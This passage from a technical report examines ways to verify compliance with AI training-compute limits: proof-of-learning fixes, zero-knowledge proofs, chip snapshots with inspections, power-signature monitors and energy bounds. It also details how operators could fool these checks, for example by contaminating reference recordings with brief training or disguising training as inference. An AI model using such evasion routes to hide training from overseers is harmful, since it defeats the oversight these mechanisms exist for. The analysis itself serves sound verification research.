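Their first repair stops the operator from choosing the starting weights and data order. The operator hashes every training example, joins the hashes with a short random number, and hashes the result to get a seed. A public formula turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single character in the data would change the seed and so the whole order. The operator therefore has to fix the data before training starts, and can't look at the weights first and then pick data to suit them.

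The second repair is a test that needs no repeated training. Language models briefly overfit to text they have just seen, meaning that they predict it better than similar text they haven't seen. Choi and colleagues measure this with:

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the training example

Memorisation is the model's loss on held-out text minus its loss on a passage from the training data. If those losses are 3.20 and 3.05, the memorisation is 0.15. It should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage and then slowly fade. An invented checkpoint doesn't show this jump for the data that supposedly produced it.

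Choi and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights. The jump appeared in the right place. It was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. On GPT-2, the test detected artificial checkpoints by sampling 1% of the data. It also detected a record that joined two separate runs, because the model's memory of older passages stopped abruptly at the join.

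A related test estimates how much of the claimed data the operator skipped. The verifier measures how much the memorisation of each passage changed over a segment, then finds the value below which 10% of held-out passages fall. If only 4% of the claimed training passages fall below that value, the operator skipped at most 4 ÷ 10, or 40%, of them. In the experiments, this estimate consistently distinguished complete training from runs that skipped as little as 5% of a segment's data.

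Together, the two repairs require the verifier to do about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, much less than repeating a tenth of the run. They don't detect extra data, though, because the verifier can't test passages it doesn't know about. This is a serious gap when the rule limits computation, since an operator who trained on twice as much data as the record lists has used twice as much computation. Repeating a segment does reveal extra data. In Choi and colleagues' tests, it detected a 50% addition when the extra text was of the same kind as the listed data, and a 5% addition when it was computer code.

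But the verifier can catch extra data only by repeating a segment that contains it. If 50 of 1,000 segments contain extra data and the verifier repeats 20 at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If only five segments contain extra data, the chance is about 10%. Large additions also cause unusually large changes in the weights, so the verifier can see where to look, but a modest addition to a few segments would escape. A developer can't hide a doubling of the whole run in a few segments, so this weakness matters more for detecting harmful data than for enforcing a limit on computation.

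The fixed data order also rules out reinforcement learning, because the model writes much of its training data during the run.

### Better records of each update

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tested proof-of-learning and proof of training data against an operator who knew the checks and adjusted the training to pass them. Both methods accepted manipulated training in at least one setting. The manipulation changed the model's answers on chosen questions but left its benchmark scores nearly the same.

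Su and colleagues' own system compares gradients instead of weights. It also checks the whole spread of differences, because a single distance can hide a large change to a few weights. It uses honest runs on different chips to set how much difference to allow. The system rejected every attack they tried and added 14.3% to the computation. They exclude some attacks from consideration, such as those on the optimizer's running averages, and assume that most members of the checking committee are honest.

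When Su and colleagues reused the limits on other data and chips, honest training failed the check in 0.055% of cases on average and 1.1% at worst. If these are rates per segment and the errors are independent, a verifier who checked 50 segments would wrongly reject about 3% of honest runs at the average rate and 42% at the worst rate. A verifier would need to repeat a failed segment on other hardware before accusing anyone.

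*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training update as it happens. Software running alongside the training program stores a fingerprint of the weights, the optimizer's state and the data, and links each entry to the one before it. It also repeats a few randomly chosen updates during the run. Training a model with two billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long with this system. The fast version depends on the operator being unable to extract or imitate the program that signs the entries, even though that program runs on the operator's own computer. This is a weak assumption for a government trying to catch a well-funded developer.

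### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a particular computation took place without revealing the weights or the data. It uses exact arithmetic, so it needs no error tolerance ε. It also covers every step it is applied to, so the verifier doesn't have to choose which steps to repeat.

The operator first commits to the weights and data by publishing a short fingerprint of them. Software then rewrites the training step as a very large set of equations between whole numbers. To show that all the equations hold, the operator answers random challenges. One common technique checks a sum with 2³⁰ terms (about a billion) in 30 rounds, each of which halves the number of terms left. An operator who starts with a wrong total will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer in some round. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system of this kind in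 which skipping an update, reordering updates or changing a setting makes the proof fail, except with negligible probability.

Producing the proof is extremely slow. The arithmetic often uses 256-bit numbers, whereas AI chips are built for 16 bits or fewer, and the proof must cover every intermediate result. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that proving one forward and backward pass of a network with 10 million weights takes tens of seconds. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that another system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier.

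The largest models so far have 13 billion weights, but only with LoRA, which leaves nearly all of the weights frozen. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system, now called VeriLoRA. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports measurements of it on an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The times below are for one training step.

| Model | Tokens in the step | Time to prove | Time to check the proof | Peak GPU memory |
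|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 64 | 38 seconds | 12 seconds | 14 GB |
| 7 billion weights | 512 | 76 seconds | 18 seconds | 19 GB |
| 7 billion weights | 2,048 | 253 seconds | 40 seconds | 40 GB |
| 13 billion weights | 2,048 | 327 seconds | 47 seconds | 56 GB |

Xia and colleagues say that proving a training step of the smaller model takes 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running it normally. The higher figure seems too high because it implies that the ordinary step took 23 milliseconds. At four operations per weight and token, LoRA on 2,048 tokens needs about 5.7 × 10¹³ operations, which would take an A100 at least 180 milliseconds at its top 16-bit speed. A ratio of no more than about 1,400 is more plausible, and it agrees with the roughly thousandfold slowdown that VeriLoRA's developers reported.

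Even a thousandfold slowdown rules out these proofs for large training runs. Proving a run that occupied 10,000 chips for a month would take 10 million chips another month. Proving a hobbyist's ninety-minute LoRA run would take about two months. Checking this system's proofs is also slower than repeating the work, since checking a step takes 40 seconds and the same GPU could redo it in under a second. The proof is still useful if the operator refuses to disclose the data.

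Liang and colleagues avoid most of the work by proving how a finished model performs instead of how the operator trained it. The operator commits to the weights, an auditor then picks test passages, and the operator proves the model's loss on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main parts of this proof take 131 seconds, however long the training lasted. The method could support a rule about what a model can do, but it provides no evidence of how much computation the training used.

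### Proving that no other run took place

Suppose a company has 1,000 chips. It uses 600 for a permitted training run and 400 for a forbidden one, and gives the verifier a complete and accurate record of the permitted run. That record would pass every check described so far, including a zero-knowledge proof of every step, because they only test whether a declared run happened as described. The forbidden run has no record to test, so verifying compliance with a ban requires evidence that no undeclared run happened.

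Better proofs of a recorded run would not show that the operator did no other training. Liu and Sharma's system can show that a particular text was not in the training data, but only for the run that the operator recorded. To rule out other runs, the verifier has to start from the hardware and account for what each chip did. One approach is to limit how much undeclared computation a chip could have performed. Shavit's approach is to make the chips produce evidence of any training, declared or not.

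In Shavit's scheme, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copies the weights in its memory. The operator keeps the copy, and the chip stores a hash of it that the operator can't change. When an inspector reads the hash, the operator must hand over the matching copy and a record of the training that produced those weights. The verifier checks the record by rerunning parts of the training, then adds up how much computation the run used.

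A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only part of it. But even that part may have millions of numbers, and the record of a different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same numbers. The company with 1,000 chips would have no permitted run to explain the snapshots from the other 400.

An operator might tamper with the firmware or hide some chips. Inspectors would therefore examine a random sample of chips in person, using a register that tracks each chip from the factory to its current owner. They need to find only one chip with a snapshot from the forbidden run. The chance that a randomly chosen chip has one is:

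q = share of chips used in the run × (1 − e^(−snapshots per day × days covered))

With one snapshot every ten days and inspections covering 30 days, the second factor is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. The chance of missing the run with s inspections is (1 − q)^s, so for a 90% chance of catching it:

s = log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − q)

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP finished within 30 days would occupy about 386 H100s at full speed. If the operator owns 100,000, q is about 0.37%, and inspectors would have to examine about 630 chips a month. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps the operator, because inspectors then have more months to find one of those chips.

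Shavit calculated the number of inspections a year for runs of several sizes:

| Computation in the run | 1,000 chips in total | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | – | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures are for catching runs that reach twice the stated size, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit does not show a violation. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

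The method works much worse at lower compute limits. Enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same world would require about 2.3 million inspections a year. At 10²² FLOP, one or two chips could finish a training run in a month, so inspectors would have to examine nearly every chip every month.

The scheme also depends on proof-of-learning, because a snapshot is useful only if the verifier can recognise a false explanation of it. Shavit acknowledges that existing methods are not provably secure, but notes that operators must submit their records without knowing which tests the verifier will run. The scheme could also require operators to log a hash of the data and settings on the chip before training starts, when nobody can know what a later snapshot will contain. This requirement, like Choi and colleagues' fixed data order, is difficult to apply to reinforcement learning.

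Operators would need to keep records of small training runs too, because an inspector can't tell from a snapshot of the weights alone whether they come from an afternoon's experiment or the first day of a forbidden run.

### A home computer with no record to show

Shavit's scheme exempts personal computers, but falling thresholds could make that exemption harder to maintain. Asking for training records can't help a verifier distinguish someone who has never trained a model from someone who trained one in secret and deleted the files, because neither has any records to show.

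Snapshots would in principle distinguish them. If the chip took one for every ten days of running time, a gaming card used for three hours a day would produce four or five a year. Most would contain textures, video frames and perhaps part of a web page. The firmware couldn't locate weights in memory, so it might have to copy the card's entire memory, up to 24 gigabytes on many cards. Because the chip stores only the hash, the owner would have to keep these copies for years, and deleting one to free up space could be mistaken for hiding evidence.

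A verifier can repeat a training step from its data and settings, but the owner couldn't recreate a missing copy of a card's memory from a game, because the contents depend on everything the player had done up to that moment.

Some snapshots would contain real network weights. DLSS weights would be easy to explain, because they are the same for every player with the same version and NVIDIA could publish their hashes. The weights of a radiance cache would be much harder to explain, because the cache trains on the player's own session. A full record of its training would have to include nearly four million examples for every second of play. A hobbyist who fine-tuned a downloaded model could save a record of the LoRA run, but would also need a training record from the company that trained the original model.

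The number of inspections would be manageable. Suppose the 8,000 gaming cards in the earlier example, which together reach 10²⁴ FLOP by training for 2.4 hours a day, are among five million monitored cards. By Shavit's method, inspectors would have to examine about 5,600 randomly chosen cards for a 90% chance of finding a snapshot from the run. If the other owners used their cards for just as long, about 1,400 of the examined cards would contain a snapshot from the past month, but on average only two or three of these cards would have one from the forbidden run. Nearly all the rest would belong to people who had only played games, and inspectors would have to look through a copy of their computer's memory to confirm this.

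A government could spare these people by requiring snapshots only while a card is training. But the card would then need a reliable way to detect training, so the scheme would again depend on a workload classifier.

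## Checking that a device ran only its declared work

A verifier can sometimes catch undeclared training without knowing what training looks like. If an operator has declared what a chip will run, the verifier can record the chip doing that work and later flag anything that differs from the recordings. Kimpson calls this a signature check and the recordings the reference.

### Recording the permitted work

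Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, described this approach for treaties between rival states. They doubted that one country could build a classifier on its own chips and rely on it in another country's data centres. The other country might use different models, software or chips, and it could adjust its training to fool the classifier. For example, if training normally used 40% of a chip's arithmetic capacity and inference used 20%, an operator could run training at half speed to match inference, and a government determined to break a treaty might accept the slowdown.

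They therefore suggested giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code. The operator would run its most common approved jobs while the inspectors confirmed what was running and recorded readings such as power use and network traffic. After that, the inspectors would need the code again only if the readings departed from the recorded pattern or the operator introduced a new kind of work. Hidden training would then have to look like a particular approved job, which is harder than just not looking like training.

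The inspectors would still see valuable secrets during their visit. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a while, with limited contact with their own government. They also admit that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the chips are running the code they are shown.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests making the recordings on similar chips that the verifier controls. For compute accounting, the verifier would add up the hours in which each chip's readings matched verified work and treat the rest as unexplained. Suppose a company runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. If 2% of those hours are unexplained, the company could have used them for about 5 × 10²² FLOP at full 16-bit speed. To rule out a run of 10²² FLOP, the verifier would have to explain about 99.6% of the hours. Baker and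 colleagues warn that the method would fail if an operator could fit approved work into fewer chip-hours without changing its signature.

### A test on one chip

Kimpson tried the signature check on one H200 with a current probe on its supply cable. The 23.4 hours of recordings cover 62 runs, and all the AI work used a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was generating text (decode), reading prompts (prefill) and idling.

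The check uses an isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data. Each of its 500 trees splits the recorded windows at random values of random features until the windows are separated. An unusual window usually takes fewer splits to separate, so it gets a higher score. Kimpson fitted the forest to recordings of declared work that included no training, then set the alarm threshold at a score that 5% of windows exceeded in more such recordings from another day.

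The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in which Kimpson had disguised training in one of five ways. Kimpson then ran it continuously over a separate test day, raising an alarm whenever it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in text generation, the shortest of which lasted 5.1 seconds. In 47 of the episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began, probably left over from the previous episode. In the other 141, the median delay before an alarm was 3 seconds.

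The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated text for only 0.475 hours, which is too short to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 6.3 an hour. The test day included no prefill. The forest flagged one of 170 prefill windows from an earlier day, but Kimpson had fitted it to those same windows. The lack of a prefill test on new data is an important gap because a real chatbot service reads prompts constantly.

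The margin between permitted and hidden work was also narrow. The threshold was 0.629, and the hidden training that most resembled declared work scored as low as 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold rose as high as 0.641. A company that served many models to varying numbers of users would have a wider range of permitted signatures, and Kimpson did not test whether hidden training could still be distinguished from them.

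### When the reference is wrong

Inspectors can accidentally leave permitted work out of the reference, for example by recording a chip while it generates text but not while it idles. The consequences depend on whether the missing work affects the threshold.

| Work used to fit the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation, prefill and idling | Text generation and idling | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
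| Text generation | Text generation | Already in alarm when 164 of the 188 began | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Text generation | Text generation and idling | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

When the recordings included no idling, the monitor was in alarm almost the whole time the chip was idle. That makes it useless, but inspectors would notice at once and could add recordings of idling.

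The mistake in the last row is more dangerous. The forest was fitted without recordings of an idle chip, so it gave idling very high scores. Recordings of idling were then used to help set the threshold, which raised it from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores for training. As a result, the monitor raised no alarm whatever the chip did, and it would have looked to the inspectors as if the operator was obeying the rules.

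A dishonest operator could cause the same failure by training during the recording session. Adding a minute and a half of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the threshold made the monitor miss every window of the hardest hidden run. The threshold is the score that 5% of the recorded windows exceed, so once about 5% of those windows contain training, the threshold rises into the range of training scores.

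If the recordings used to fit the forest include training, the forest learns to treat it as normal. With about four minutes of training added to 57 minutes of declared work, the monitor flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run, though it still flagged all of a LoRA run.

Inspectors can expose some of these failures by running known training on the chip and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, while the one in the last row of the table flagged 0.17%. But ordinary training is an easy test, and after the minute and a half of contamination, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of it while missing the hidden run entirely. The test cases therefore have to resemble declared work as closely as hidden training would. So the verifier needs examples of disguised training to test the signature check's monitor, even though building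 it requires none.

References also go out of date. Kimpson built small references from about four minutes of text generation on one day. On average, they flagged 29% of text generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. The same program on the same chip evidently looks a little different from day to day. Kimpson recommends recording over several days, with inspectors present to make sure nothing else is running.

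### What an alarm means

An alarm from a signature check shows that the chip did something undeclared, which may not have been training. When Kimpson ran undeclared programs that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. These alarms were correct under the rules of the test, but the programs' scores fell in the same range as those of training, so a higher score does not make training more likely. The monitor also flagged every window of a run that computed updates and threw them away.

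Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which requires inspectors to investigate but doesn't prove a violation. The operator might have installed a software update or made a mistake in the declaration. This approach is workable when inspectors can visit the site and ask what happened.

The signature check can also make the opposite error, because declared work can contribute to training. If a company declares that its chips generate text, the check will accept them even when the text is used in a reinforcement-learning run.

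### How much computation a power reading can rule out

The energy a chip used limits how much undeclared work it could have done, which a signature check doesn't measure. Kimpson and colleagues derived a formula for this limit in the study of hidden computation described earlier. The formula expresses all work as a share of the chip's capacity, meaning the most operations the chip could perform during the measurement in the declared number format. The declared work takes up a share h, and β is the largest share of hidden work that the energy reading can't rule out.

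As explained earlier, the number of hidden operations can't exceed the total uncertainty in energy divided by r_cov, the least energy a hidden operation can take. Each declared operation adds r_hi − r_lo to that uncertainty, because an operator can do the declared work at the lowest plausible energy, r_lo, while the verifier has to allow for the highest, r_hi. As a share of capacity, the limit is s·h + b, where:

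s = (r_hi − r_lo) ÷ r_cov

b = uncertainty in overhead ÷ (r_cov × capacity)

The hidden work also has to fit on the chip. The declared work occupies at least a share h of the time, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, it can reach (1 − h)γ of capacity in the time left. Both limits apply, so the smaller one counts:

β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)γ]

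With the A100 figures given earlier, s is (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or about 2.14. The overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts. Running hidden operations at the chip's full 16-bit rate of 312 trillion a second would take at least 159 watts, so b is 41.2 ÷ 159, or about 0.26. The chip's full 8-bit rate is twice its full 16-bit rate, so γ is 2.

| Declared share of capacity, h | Limit from energy, s·h + b | Limit from speed, (1 − h)γ | β |
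|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.70 | 1.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The worst case is the 1.16 mentioned earlier, which is more than the chip's entire capacity in the declared format. It occurs at h = 0.42, where the two limits meet. At this and any higher value of h, the power readings don't tighten the limit, because the verifier could work out the same limit from the declaration and the chip's published speed.

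The meter is more useful when the chip has little declared work. At h = 0.10 it lowers the limit from 1.80 to 0.47. But an operator who declares a chip idle could still use 26% of its capacity for hidden work, or about 81 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

Real schedules may never reach these limits, which assume that the chip runs at its published top speed. With the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.91. In real runs at h = 0.216, they hid 41% of capacity, while the formula gives a limit of 0.72. The true limit for that case is therefore between 0.41 and 0.72, which is still a lot of undetected computation.

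The formula also works only if the operator did the declared work. An operator who skipped it could use the time and energy meant for it on something else. The verifier therefore needs a separate check, such as repeating parts of the work. For language-model inference, *DiFR* (2025) describes how the verifier can regenerate sample answers with the same random choices and compare the results.

### What lowers the limit

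More information about the declared work reduces s, while restrictions on the hidden work reduce both s and b. Each row of this table includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added assumption | What changes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work used the declared number format | Starting point | 1.16 |
| The verifier can repeat the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed | Uncertainty per declared operation falls from 1.09 to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
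| Hidden work takes as much energy as real language-model layers | Least energy per hidden operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| The chip was never cold and idle during the measurement | Uncertainty in overhead falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

The 0.05 picojoules of uncertainty that remain after the verifier repeats the work allow for differences between the verifier's chip and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assumed this figure after finding that three other A100s agreed with the first to within 2–3%. If the verifier had to use a different kind of chip and the uncertainty were 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

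Knowing the clock speed is essential because a chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, and a higher voltage raises the energy of every operation. If the operator can secretly choose the speed, repeating the work barely helps and β stays at about 1. An antenna beside the chip might eventually detect its clock speed.

The largest reduction after that comes from assuming that the hidden work is useful. The figure of 0.51 picojoules is for multiplying zeros, which uses little energy because few of the chip's transistors switch, but produces nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues measured a layer of a real language model, stored in 8-bit numbers and processing real text, in two configurations. The one that used less energy needed at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. Other useful work might need less, so the β of 0.059 holds only for hidden work that uses at least as much energy per operation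 as these two examples. Most of the remaining β comes from uncertainty about overhead, and a trustworthy direct measurement of overhead would reduce β to about 0.030.

All of this uses only the total energy. Changes in power over time contain further information, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated a tracker for whole data centres that uses these changes to find training.

### Applying the checks to a home computer

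A signature check on a home computer would need a reference for everything its owner runs. Kimpson's reference included about 43 minutes of text generation, recorded on three days. The Steam store added 16,115 games between January and 20 August, according to Notebookcheck's *Steam averages almost 70 new games a day in 2026* (2026). Recording each new game for 43 minutes would take about 50 hours of play a day, even for only one graphics card and one quality setting. Games would probably need longer recordings than a chatbot because their workload depends on what the player does.

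If someone played a game that the verifier had not yet recorded, the monitor would be in alarm for nearly the whole session, as it was with Kimpson's undeclared programs. The alarm would correctly indicate that the game was missing from the reference, but not whether the device was training an AI model.

A recording made in a laboratory also might not work on somebody else's card. Kimpson used the same H200 throughout, and one advantage of the signature check is that the verifier doesn't have to transfer a model from one chip to another. Owners could record their own games at home, but then nobody would check that they hadn't included the minute and a half of training that can stop the monitor from raising an alarm. Even some honest recordings would contain training, because a game with a radiance cache trains a small network as it runs. A monitor that learned to accept the game might also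 learn to accept some kinds of training.

False alarms would be a problem at large scale even on idle computers. Kimpson reported one false alarm in 8.35 idle hours, which is too little evidence for a reliable rate. If that rate were typical, a million computers that each sat idle for an hour a day would raise about 120,000 false alarms a day.

The limit on hidden computation is no easier to apply to a game. Calculating it requires the number of operations in the declared work, and a player can't know in advance how many the game will perform in a session. The A100 calculation also assumes a single known number format, but a game uses several. The verifier can't repeat the session to measure its energy use either, because the session depended on every move the player made.

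A power reading would be most informative when the owner says the computer is idle. Suppose a smart plug leaves 38 watts unexplained, its typical error in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, and the energy figures for the A100 also apply to a gaming card. At 2.53 picojoules per operation, 38 watts could power about 15 trillion hidden operations a second. One computer would need about 21 years to reach 10²² operations, but 8,000 running continuously would reach 10²⁴ in about three months. The reading can therefore rule out a large training run on a single computer, but not that computer's participation in a shared run.

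### Closed lists and open-ended use

Both checks work best when the list of permitted work is short and rarely changes. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be true of many AI data centres, where a large share of the chips would run a few popular models. They also mention a stricter arrangement in which an international authority would issue approved code for specific jobs, such as running a particular language model on a particular server, and the chips would block any other code.

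*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a way to check the computation itself. The developer would declare each operation, in advance or as the chip performs it, and a separate secure processor would recompute a random portion of the results. Altering only the power signature would not defeat this check. The design relies on AI work being mostly simple operations on large blocks of numbers, so it would be much harder to apply to a game.

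A closed list is harder to apply to data centres that also do scientific computing. Baker and colleagues suggest that their operators could move the scientific work to ordinary processors, let inspectors examine the code, or disclose the work when it isn't sensitive. A university could probably accept one of these options for a weather model, but it would be less willing to register every short program a student writes.

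Some consumer hardware already uses closed lists. Game consoles normally run only software that the manufacturer has approved, and people buy them anyway. A similar list for personal computers would have to cover far more than games. If it included a general programming language such as Python, it would in effect allow training, because anyone can write a training program in that language. The same is true of a web browser that lets pages use the graphics card. Leaving such tools off the list would stop people from programming their own computers, mainly to prevent small training runs that no current proposal forbids.

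If owners remain free to run what they like, undeclared work is normal and an alarm about it has little value. A classifier that recognises training at least tests for the activity the rule covers, and it can be applied to unregistered programs. It would still make all the mistakes described earlier on unfamiliar games. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, which avoids the problem by leaving smaller users alone.
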